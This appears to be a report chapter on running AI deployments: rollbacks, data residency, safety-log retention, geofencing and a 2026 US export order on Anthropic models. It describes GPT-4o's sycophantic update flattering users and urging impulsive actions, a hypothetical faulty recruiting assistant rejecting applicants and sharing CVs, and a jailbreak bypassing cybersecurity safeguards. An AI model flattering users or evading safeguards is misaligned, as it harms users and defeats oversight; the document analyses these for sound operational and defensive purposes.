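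Claude was also easier to replace at the Pentagon than the agents many companies will soon use. Kahn said it worked more like a chatbot than an agent there, summarising information on top of existing software with no connection to weapons. Replacing an agent that carries out long tasks with its own tools would take more testing, because any change in how it uses a tool could change what it does.

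Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

The removal may not be final. A California court set aside one designation of Anthropic in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If Anthropic wins, a judge could require agencies and contractors to undo much of what they have done. That would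 be easier if they had kept the prompts and settings they used with Claude.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version known to work. It avoids most of the problems of a new model, because engineers wrote the old prompts and tools for the old version. But every part of the old version must still be available.

| What to keep | What happens without it |
|---|---|
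| Weights | No rollback is possible; a deployer that rents its model depends on the host to keep the old version running |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The old model receives instructions written for the new one |
| Safety classifiers and thresholds | The filters may miss weaknesses that only the old model has |
| Other settings, such as answer length and randomness | Answers differ from those that passed the earlier tests |
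| Serving capacity | Users wait or get errors while machines load the old weights |

These parts should share one version number. If five parts each have an old and a new version, 32 combinations are possible, and the team has probably tested only two of them, the one with every part old and the one with every part new. An engineer who restores the old model during an incident but forgets to restore the old prompt puts an untested system into service.

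Capacity often determines how quickly a host can roll back a model. Suppose a host has moved all 1,000 machines running a model to a new version. If it reloads 100 machines at a time, and each batch takes two hours to load and check, the rollback takes 20 hours. Keeping 100 machines on the old version for a week after each release would cut this to 18 hours and, more usefully, confirm that the old version still runs. The host would still have to reload the other 900 machines, because 100 could not serve all the users.

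A deployer can ask for a fixed version of a hosted model so that updates don't arrive without warning. This helps only until the host retires that version, and an old version also falls behind newer ones. The appeals court made a similar point about Claude. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, but the judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

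### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only what the system does next. Suppose a faulty version of the recruiting assistant runs for three days with permission to send emails and write notes for its own later use. It rejects 60 applicants by mistake, records in its notes that a manager "does not want career changers", and sends 200 CVs to an outside background-checking service. On the fourth day the engineers restore the old version.

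The rejections have already gone out. The employer can write to all 60 people again, but some may have accepted other jobs. The notes are a less obvious problem. The old version will read them and may keep excluding career changers, even though its weights never had the fault. The background-checking service still has the CVs. The employer can ask it to delete them but may have no way to confirm that it did.

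Some preparation makes this cleanup much easier. If the system records which version wrote each note, engineers can remove the notes from those three days and keep the rest. If it holds every rejection for 24 hours before sending it, and the 60 rejections came at an even rate, about 20 are still unsent when the rollback begins, and the employer can cancel them. The delay does little harm in recruitment, but it would be unacceptable in an assistant that sends fraud warnings to bank customers.

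### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of its April 2025 rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's second postmortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

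The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems.

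By the measure used here, the time to effect was about two days, from the conclusion reached on Sunday to the end of the rollback on Tuesday. It was sensible to make the prompt change as well, because it provided a partial fix within hours, while the full rollback took another day. Users had the faulty model for longer than two days because OpenAI took about two days after the release to recognise the problem. Even a one-minute rollback would have left most of that exposure unchanged.

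Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later explained that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update shows how an average can hide a regression, since the model pleased users on the whole while becoming more sycophantic, which OpenAI wasn't measuring. OpenAI said it would in future treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

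The rollback couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. The previous version was also not necessarily safe, because "known to work" can only mean that a version passed the tests its operator had at the time. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, later sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o, all of which took place before the withdrawn update. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

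### When the older version is worse

Sometimes an operator knows the older version is unsafe. If the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June developed a fault, for example, returning to the launch version would make the Amazon researchers' technique work again, and attackers would have had plenty of time to study it. Anthropic would do better to widen the block temporarily or send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

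An older version can also be unlawful. Suppose the recruiting employer releases its Colorado rules on 30 December 2026, finds a fault on 2 January and restores the previous week's version. That version has no rules for Colorado, whose law took effect on 1 January. Restoring old data carries a similar risk, because it can bring back records the employer has since deleted at an applicant's request. If a ban covers a supplier, as the Pentagon's did, no earlier version of that supplier's model is allowed.

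A team can keep the legal rules outside the bundle that a rollback restores. The model, prompt and settings go back together, while the rules and any urgent safety classifiers stay at their newest version. This combination may never have run before, so the team should test older models with the current rules before it needs to roll back. It should also keep a short list of versions it may return to, and remove a version as soon as somebody finds a serious flaw in it or a new law prohibits it. If the list is empty, the employer has to use its standby or switch the feature off.

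## Controlling where data is stored and processed

Replacing a model can send data to another company or country without changing anything the user sees. Requests to the Claude models in Microsoft's Copilot assistant leave Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft turned those models on by default for commercial customers, except in the EU and UK, where they are off by default. An employer with rules about where applicants' data may go has to check that it still complies whenever it changes a model. If the rules change, it may also have to move the data, even if it keeps the same model.

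### Four meanings of data residency

A data residency rule requires a company to keep data within a territory, but "keep" can refer to four things:

- Storage: where the files, logs and backups are
- Processing: where the model runs when it reads them
- Access: where the people who can open them work
- Jurisdiction: whose courts can order a company to disclose them

Suppose the recruiting employer opens an office in Munich and stores its applicants' CVs in Frankfurt with an American cloud provider. The model may still run in Virginia, and a support engineer in India may open a log to investigate a fault. A US court may also order the provider to hand over the CVs, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data in an American provider's "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are.

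Developers' terms treat storage and processing separately. Anthropic's *Data residency* explains that customers of its own API can restrict the model to running in the United States or let it run anywhere, but can store data only in the United States. The Munich office would have to rent Claude through a cloud provider instead. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs models inside only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a customer picks the UK region, their data is stored in the UK, but the model may process their prompts in another country. OpenAI's commitment also excludes "system data", such as account details and usage statistics.

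### What a routing change leaves behind

Suppose the Munich office starts with an endpoint (the network address that receives its requests) that can use data centres anywhere. The lawyers then decide that applicants' data must stay in the EU. An engineer changes one line at the gateway, and new requests go to an EU endpoint within minutes. But the system has already copied the old requests to several places:

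| Copy | After the switch |
|---|---|
| Gateway log | Stays where the employer keeps its logs; new entries go there too |
| Cache, which saves the model from rereading a repeated prompt | New copies form where the model runs; old ones expire within 24 hours at OpenAI |
| Search index of applicants' documents | Stays until engineers migrate or rebuild it |
| Host's safety log | Depends on the host |
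| Backups | Stay until they expire or somebody deletes them |
| Fine-tuning examples | Stay until somebody deletes them; the tuned model keeps their effects |

The two largest cloud companies have different rules for where they store safety logs. If Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps a prompt to check for abuse, it stores the copy in the region that processed the request, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft stores such copies in the geography the customer chose, even if the model ran elsewhere. Routing requests to a different region would therefore change where AWS stores future safety logs, but not where Microsoft stores them.

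How long the change takes depends on what the lawyers meant by residency. If they only wanted processing to move to Europe, the engineer can finish that afternoon. If they wanted every copy out of the United States, it could take longer. Suppose the host deletes safety logs after 30 days and the employer's backups expire after 90. The change then takes 90 days unless someone deletes the logs and backups sooner. The employer can delete its backups, but it may have to ask the host to delete the logs.

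Settings don't always carry over between regions either. On Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, a company sets its retention policy separately in each region, and the setting "does not propagate to other Regions", according to AWS's *Data retention*. An engineer who adds a second European region as a backup has to set the policy again there.

### How regional endpoints work

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area, such as London or Frankfurt. An endpoint can be tied to one region, to a zone such as the EU, or to none. With the two wider options, the host uses cross-region inference, sending each request to whichever region has spare capacity. This gives the customer more capacity but less control over where requests are processed.

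Controlling where data is processed usually costs about 10% more. OpenAI adds 10% for regional endpoints on its recent models, and Anthropic charges 10% extra to keep processing in the United States. AWS says its global option saves about 10%. AWS also records the region that processed each request, and Anthropic's API returns the location with every answer, so engineers can verify a change from the logs. Microsoft publishes a policy file that stops staff from creating global deployments.

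An endpoint's name does not reliably show where the model runs. InfoQ (2026) reported in July on a European endpoint for Claude that Microsoft hosted in Sweden, but its deployment type was "Global Standard", so the model could run anywhere. Microsoft's EU data zone limits where processing happens, but in May it included data centres in Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and Microsoft may add locations within its wider European boundary without notice. In *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, AWS makes a firmer promise never to change the list of regions behind an existing zone endpoint, although the global list can grow.

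Strict rules can also exclude the newest models and features. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, describes a company whose compliance team required all processing to happen in London. The engineers tried the newest endpoint, ran into a limitation and went back to an older one. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's API runs only three models locally.

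Suppose that, in an emergency, a government orders the employer to stop using data centres in one EU country. AWS warns that blocking any region on a zone endpoint's list can make requests to that endpoint fail, so the employer could not rely on just blocking that country's region in its AWS account. It would need a single-region endpoint that it had already tested, with enough capacity for all its traffic.

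A regional endpoint controls only where the model processes data. Anthropic says its US-only setting doesn't change where connected services such as Slack or Google Drive process data. If the recruiting assistant sends CVs to a background-checking service, the employer has to find out separately where that service's servers are.

### Customer-held keys and sovereign clouds

Some hosts let customers control the encryption keys for their stored data, an option listed in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. If the customer withdraws a key, every copy that depends on it soon becomes unreadable, including backups that would take weeks to find and delete. This is one of the fastest data controls, and the customer can reverse it by restoring the key. However, it can block more data than the customer intends, because a single key may protect the files of every office.

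Encryption protects stored data much better than data in use. A model can't read an encrypted CV, so it has to be decrypted first. If a court demands stored files from a host without the key, the host can hand over only encrypted text, but its machines still handle readable prompts whenever a recruiter asks a question.

Access by the host's staff is a separate problem. Microsoft uses reviewers based in the European Economic Area to check suspected abuse involving models deployed there. For some other work, staff elsewhere can reach coded personal data through virtual machines inside Microsoft's European boundary, and Microsoft says no data persists outside it. European regulators can treat this access as a transfer because someone in another country can read the data, even though the files stay in Europe.

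A sovereign cloud is meant to address access and jurisdiction as well as data location. It usually has its own local staff, control systems and legal entity. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026 and runs separately from AWS's other regions. AWS warns in its documentation that services may differ there, so an application that works in AWS's Frankfurt region may need changes before it can move.

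The legal protection is less certain than the technical separation, because the parent company is still American. Microsoft has a similar problem. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened. Using a European-owned host or running downloaded weights on the employer's own machines reduces this risk, but either may mean using a weaker model.

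### Schrems II and Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

Companies have already had to respond to a sudden change in residency law. In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schrems II* that US surveillance law didn't protect Europeans' data well enough. The court invalidated Privacy Shield, which more than 5,000 companies used to send personal data to the United States, and allowed no grace period.

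The court kept another legal route, a set of standard contract clauses, but required companies to check whether the destination country's law undermined the clauses. If it did, companies had to add protections such as encryption or stop the transfer. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, advised that encryption could be enough if a foreign host only stored the data. But if the host had to read the data, as it does when running a language model on it, and the host's government had excessive powers to obtain the data, the board could not think of any adequate technical measure.

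Contracts and data centres both took years to catch up:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The court annuls Privacy Shield, with immediate effect |
| 2021 | The EU issues new contract clauses; Microsoft announces its EU Data Boundary |
| December 2022 | Companies' deadline for replacing the old clauses |
| January 2023 | Boundary phase 1: customer data in Microsoft's main cloud services |
| July 2023 | The EU approves a replacement for Privacy Shield |
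| January 2024 | Boundary phase 2: personal data with codes in place of names |
| February 2025 | Boundary phase 3: data from technical support |

The last deadline for contracts came 29 months after the judgment. Microsoft took about four years to complete its EU Data Boundary, from the announcement in 2021 to the end of phase 3 (Neowin, *Microsoft completes EU Data Boundary solution*). It had planned to finish by the middle of 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The work involved hundreds of product teams and thousands of developers, according to *Microsoft completes landmark EU Data Boundary, offering enhanced data residency and transparency* (Brill and Lorimer, 2025). By the time Microsoft finished, the law had changed again and many of the transfers were easier to justify.

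The boundary was still useful to customers because it reduced the number of transfers they had to assess, according to a Microsoft FAQ reposted by BSD Insight (2025). A company that had rented services inside the boundary would also have less to change if the replacement for Privacy Shield failed. The European Court of Justice had already annulled its two predecessors, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A lower EU court dismissed a challenge to the current arrangement in September 2025, according to Bossi Malafosse, and the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the next month. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the arrangement "politically fragile" and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. An employer can therefore include a third annulment in its list of likely changes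 and test an EU endpoint before it needs one.

Even this boundary has exceptions. Microsoft may transfer essential data out of Europe to respond to some security threats. In 2026 it also introduced flex routing, which lets Copilot run models in the United States, Canada or Australia when European demand peaks. Microsoft turned this on by default for eligible European customers who joined after 25 March. The default for older customers varies, and schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* notes that it may be off for large businesses and public bodies.

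Stored data mostly stays in Europe under flex routing, and an administrator can turn the feature off at any time. But a company that checked its settings in 2025 and never looked again could have had prompts processed in Australia without ever deciding to allow it. Employers should check location settings regularly, much as they should send daily test requests to detect a retuned classifier.

### Changing providers under the EU Data Act

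If no setting at the current provider satisfies a new rule, the customer has to leave. The EU Data Act gives cloud customers rights that make leaving easier. Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime* dates these rights to 12 September 2025 and lists the barriers they address, including high charges for taking data out and incompatible systems.

A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. The process can therefore take three months, or nine with the extension. These limits help an employer plan a move, but switching this way is far too slow to comply with an order that takes effect on receipt.

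From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. Until then, they may recover only costs directly linked to the switch. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, points out that customers will still pay ordinary service fees, their own migration costs and some charges for moving data between two providers that they use in parallel. These data charges affect a warm standby, because an employer that copies its search index to a second provider every night is using both providers rather than switching.

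The right to take data away doesn't include the provider's model. The Munich office could export its CVs, prompts and test cases, but probably not the weights of a closed model it had fine-tuned.

The switching rules may soon change too. A proposed Digital Omnibus on data and privacy, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act, would exempt some older contracts from part of them. Greenberg Traurig describes the exemptions as "rather narrow" and limited to contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. An employer that relies on an older contract should check which rights it would keep.

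### Keeping prompts for safety monitoring

Residency and privacy rules lead companies to keep fewer copies of data, but safety monitoring often works better when they keep more. These aims conflicted when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Bedrock had run earlier Claude models without sharing prompts with Anthropic, and InfoQ (2026) explains that this guarantee helped the service pass customers' legal and security reviews. To use Fable 5, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which required 30 days of retention and human review. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

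Anthropic had a good reason for the rule, because a system that deletes each request after checking it can't detect repeated attempts at a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may also show up only across many requests. Stored traffic could also help in an emergency, such as when researchers report a new jailbreak. A developer with 30 days of prompts can then look for people who have already used it, rather than only trying to block the next attempt.

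The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A 30-day log can comply if the developer shows that it needs one, but nearly all the requests in it will be harmless. If the recruiting employer sends 2,000 requests a day, the log holds 60,000 at a time, of which about six would be harmful at the invented rate used earlier of 1 in 10,000. The rest would include CVs and perhaps health information that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

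Anthropic limited access to the log from the start. Its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags the content, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do. These limits weren't enough for many banks and other regulated firms. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, such firms may have to notify all their customers and change contracts before another company can hold their data. Some also have rules about who may see legal or medical material.

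The arrangements then changed quickly. AWS now keeps Fable 5 and 5.1 prompts in its own systems for up to 30 days, and AWS staff do any human review. A customer whose account forbids retention gets an error when it calls one of these models, which is much better than storing the prompt without telling the customer. But that customer can't use Fable as an emergency backup until somebody changes the setting or AWS and Anthropic approve an exception.

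In August OpenAI previewed a system that automatically checks for patterns across requests while the content stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity, even when the system flags a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement that data be logged. Anthropic soon announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff.

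According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default for Fable 5.2, and eligible customers can avoid this only under a temporary arrangement that Anthropic may withdraw. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change. OpenAI also limits its promise of zero retention. It can end zero retention on particular models for particular customers if it needs to investigate severe risks, and it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse.

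Customer-held logs are a decent compromise for a bank that wants to catch a thief using its stolen API keys. They offer less protection if the attacker is the person who controls the logs. A campaign spread over ten companies' accounts may also be harder to detect if each company stores its log separately.

### Permission in one country and computation in another

Some designers want to keep the power to approve AI work in Europe while letting the work itself happen elsewhere. *Authority Can Stay European Even if Computation Crosses Borders*, a proposal on the European Commission's Futurium forum, would do it like this:

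1. A server in Europe checks the purpose of a request and the privacy and location rules that apply to it.
2. If the request passes, a server abroad runs the model.
3. The European server checks a digital fingerprint that should show that the approved model produced the answer.
4. It records a receipt and releases the answer.

The business would keep a detailed receipt, and auditors would get a shorter one that reveals less about the people involved. The design could give a small European company access to cheaper or scarcer computers abroad. The company could also change its rules quickly, because it could update a policy engine in Europe and refuse the next request without changing anything on the foreign server. The proposal presents no measurements. A dishonest operator could also report the approved model's fingerprint while running another model, unless the hardware could prove which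 one ran.

The main legal doubt is whether this arrangement complies with EU transfer rules, which apply to personal data sent abroad even if a server in Europe approved the request. By the time the European server withholds an answer, the foreign server has already processed the applicant's CV, and a foreign court can order its operator to disclose any data it kept.

European regulators' 2021 guidance allows a company, under strict conditions, to split the data itself between processors in different countries so that none of them can identify anyone. That could work for some calculations, but a language model can't compare applicants if it receives only an unreadable fragment of each CV.

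Replacing names with codes and keeping the key in Europe is more practical. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that such data may not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. But a CV with a university, three employers and exact dates can identify someone without a name. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for this kind of coding. Until those standards exist, the Munich office could reasonably draft job advertisements on a server anywhere in the world and send CVs only to the EU endpoint.

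## Blocking access by place or nationality

Sending CVs only to an EU endpoint controls where a model runs. A government may also want to control who uses the model, based on their location or nationality. Blocking by location, or geofencing, is fairly easy to set up but also fairly easy to evade. Blocking by nationality is much harder, because most online services have never asked their users for proof of nationality. This is why a US order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown of two models in June 2026.

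### How a service works out where a user is

Requests don't arrive with a verified location, so the service has to infer one:

| Signal | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Where the internet connection appears to be | A VPN substitutes the address of a server elsewhere |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | People keep their cards when they move; free users have none |
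| Phone number | The country that issued it | People keep their numbers too, and can rent foreign ones |
| Device | GPS position, time zone or app-store country | Users can refuse to share their position, or fake it |
| Identity document | Nationality, and sometimes an address | The check is slow and intrusive; the address may be old |

Most geofences use the IP address because every request has one. The service looks up the address in a database that assigns blocks of addresses to places. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), a Virginia Tech study, tested four such databases against 37,302 known locations in 175 countries. Nabi's *Why IP Geolocation Can't Be Trusted for Mobile Networks* reports that the median errors in this test were 3 to 16 km on fixed broadband and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Mobile carriers cause much of the problem by sharing one address among many subscribers spread over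 a wide area. In Africa, more than two-thirds of the estimates were wrong by over 100 km, compared with less than a quarter in Europe and North America. All four databases had much the same weaknesses, so changing supplier wouldn't help.

Geofencing a country, such as Italy, is much more reliable than geofencing a state, such as Colorado. A location estimate that is off by 200 km often still falls in the right country. *IP Geolocation Accuracy*, an article by InfoSniper, a company that sells location lookups, cites a study of over 2 billion samples in which databases usually got the country right but, at every finer level, put at least a third of the samples in the wrong region.

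IP geolocation databases sometimes get the country wrong. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) used network response times to correct suspicious entries, and about 30% of the corrected addresses turned out to be in a different country. The error rate for ordinary users should be far lower, since these addresses already looked wrong.

VPNs usually let more people past a block than database errors do. A VPN relays a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service receives only that server's address. Suppose a service has 20,000 users in Italy, its database correctly identifies 99% of Italian connections, and 10% of the users turn on a VPN after a block. Then 2,000 people get through by using VPNs, and about 180 of the rest get through because of database errors.

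The service can also block addresses that belong to VPN companies, but this cuts off people whose employers require a VPN and misses VPNs that route traffic through ordinary homes. Combining signals helps a little. An Italian bank card used from a Swiss IP address looks suspicious, but it could belong to one of the thousands of Italians who commute to Switzerland.

### Blocking only what a request reveals

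An operator can apply a restriction selectively only if the information it has when a request arrives is enough to tell whether the restriction applies. Otherwise, it has to block the smallest group it can identify that includes everyone the restriction covers.

Suppose a new rule bars 30 of the recruiting employer's 200 users from a model. If the gateway can look up each user's status in the personnel records, it can block just those 30. If it can identify only the office a request comes from, its accuracy depends on where the 30 work. Suppose 25 are among the 60 users in Munich and five are among the 140 in Denver. Blocking Munich stops 35 people unnecessarily and misses the five in Denver. If the rule allows no misses, the employer has to block both offices, even though the rule covers only 15% of the users.

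The size of the block depends on how many mistakes the rule allows and on what the operator knows. Both factors caused problems for Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted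 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Within hours it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. The US order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes.

Anthropic could have kept serving the United States that evening by blocking foreign IP addresses, but some foreign people would still have had access. Pew Research Center's estimates for 2023 imply that about 5% of US residents were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and foreign users with VPNs would also have got through. A geofence might have been acceptable if the order had asked for reasonable efforts, but the order applied to every foreign person and carried criminal penalties, so a careful lawyer would probably have advised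 switching everything off.

Even a passport check would not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules define a "foreign person" as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, but one on a work visa is. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents as well as passports from people who had signed up with little more than an email address.

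### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government's concern began with the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with officials the day before the order, according to media reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

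One official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

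The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. At a House hearing in July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he said the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to.

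Anthropic gives a very different account of the same day. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier notice of a national security threat. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the concern, and that the technique found a few minor, previously known software flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would halt across the industry.

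More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic. Others thought the company had invited the order by calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this technique, although it ran the tests itself. The government may have had intelligence that it couldn't release. But even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users. Even if applied perfectly, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic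 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legal convenience is a better explanation for the condition. Commerce could already restrict exports immediately by sending an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used this tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce had no equivalent tool for ordering a company to fix a classifier.

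### How access came back

Commerce first eased the restriction on 26 June, when it allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption included the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could apply this condition because it now had to check only whether a customer was on the list, which it could do from the customer's account without checking anyone's nationality.

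Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). To be able to remove an institution quickly, a developer in this position should keep the list in a policy file.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). General access, which had been shut off within a few hours, took 19 days to restore. It returned on 1 July with the retrained classifier in place. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore those routes separately.

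### Deemed exports and the customer's software

Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Suppose one of the employer's recruiters in Denver is an Indian citizen on a work visa. If a model is under export control and using it counts as a release, answering her question about forty applicants could be an illegal export to India. She may not know which model answered, because the gateway chose it.

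Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns customers to look beyond direct logins. A controlled model may sit behind a sales tool, an autonomous agent or a fallback that nobody has used for months. Some integrations also adopt the newest model automatically. An employer with a gateway could apply the restriction like this:

```
rule controlled-model, version 1
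  if    model is on the controlled list
  and   user.export_status is not "cleared"
  then  use a permitted model
```

"Cleared" would cover citizens, permanent residents and anyone with a licence. Agents complicate the rule because several people may read one agent's work. If a cleared engineer's agent posts results to a channel that the whole Munich office can see, the employer would need to check everyone with access to the output, not just the engineer, or keep the agent on a permitted model.

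Chip makers, defence contractors and universities already use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may access what. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI developers should use them for their own staff. The checks need care because they can lead to discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizen workers.

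Using a hosted model probably does not count as an export, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

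Some arguments support the Commerce Department's position. Harvard Law Review notes that a rival with enough of a model's answers can use them to train its own, so access may transfer some of the technology. Rozenshtein adds that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but it's a weaker reason to bar a Canadian from using the model to draft a contract.

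No court has decided whether such an order is lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An employer that receives a similar order will have to comply long before a court rules on it.

### Conditions that were easier to apply

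In 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT concerning people in Italy. OpenAI could estimate who was in Italy from IP addresses, so it blocked access there and kept serving other countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose. The authority still got what it wanted, because OpenAI made privacy changes to get its Italian users back.

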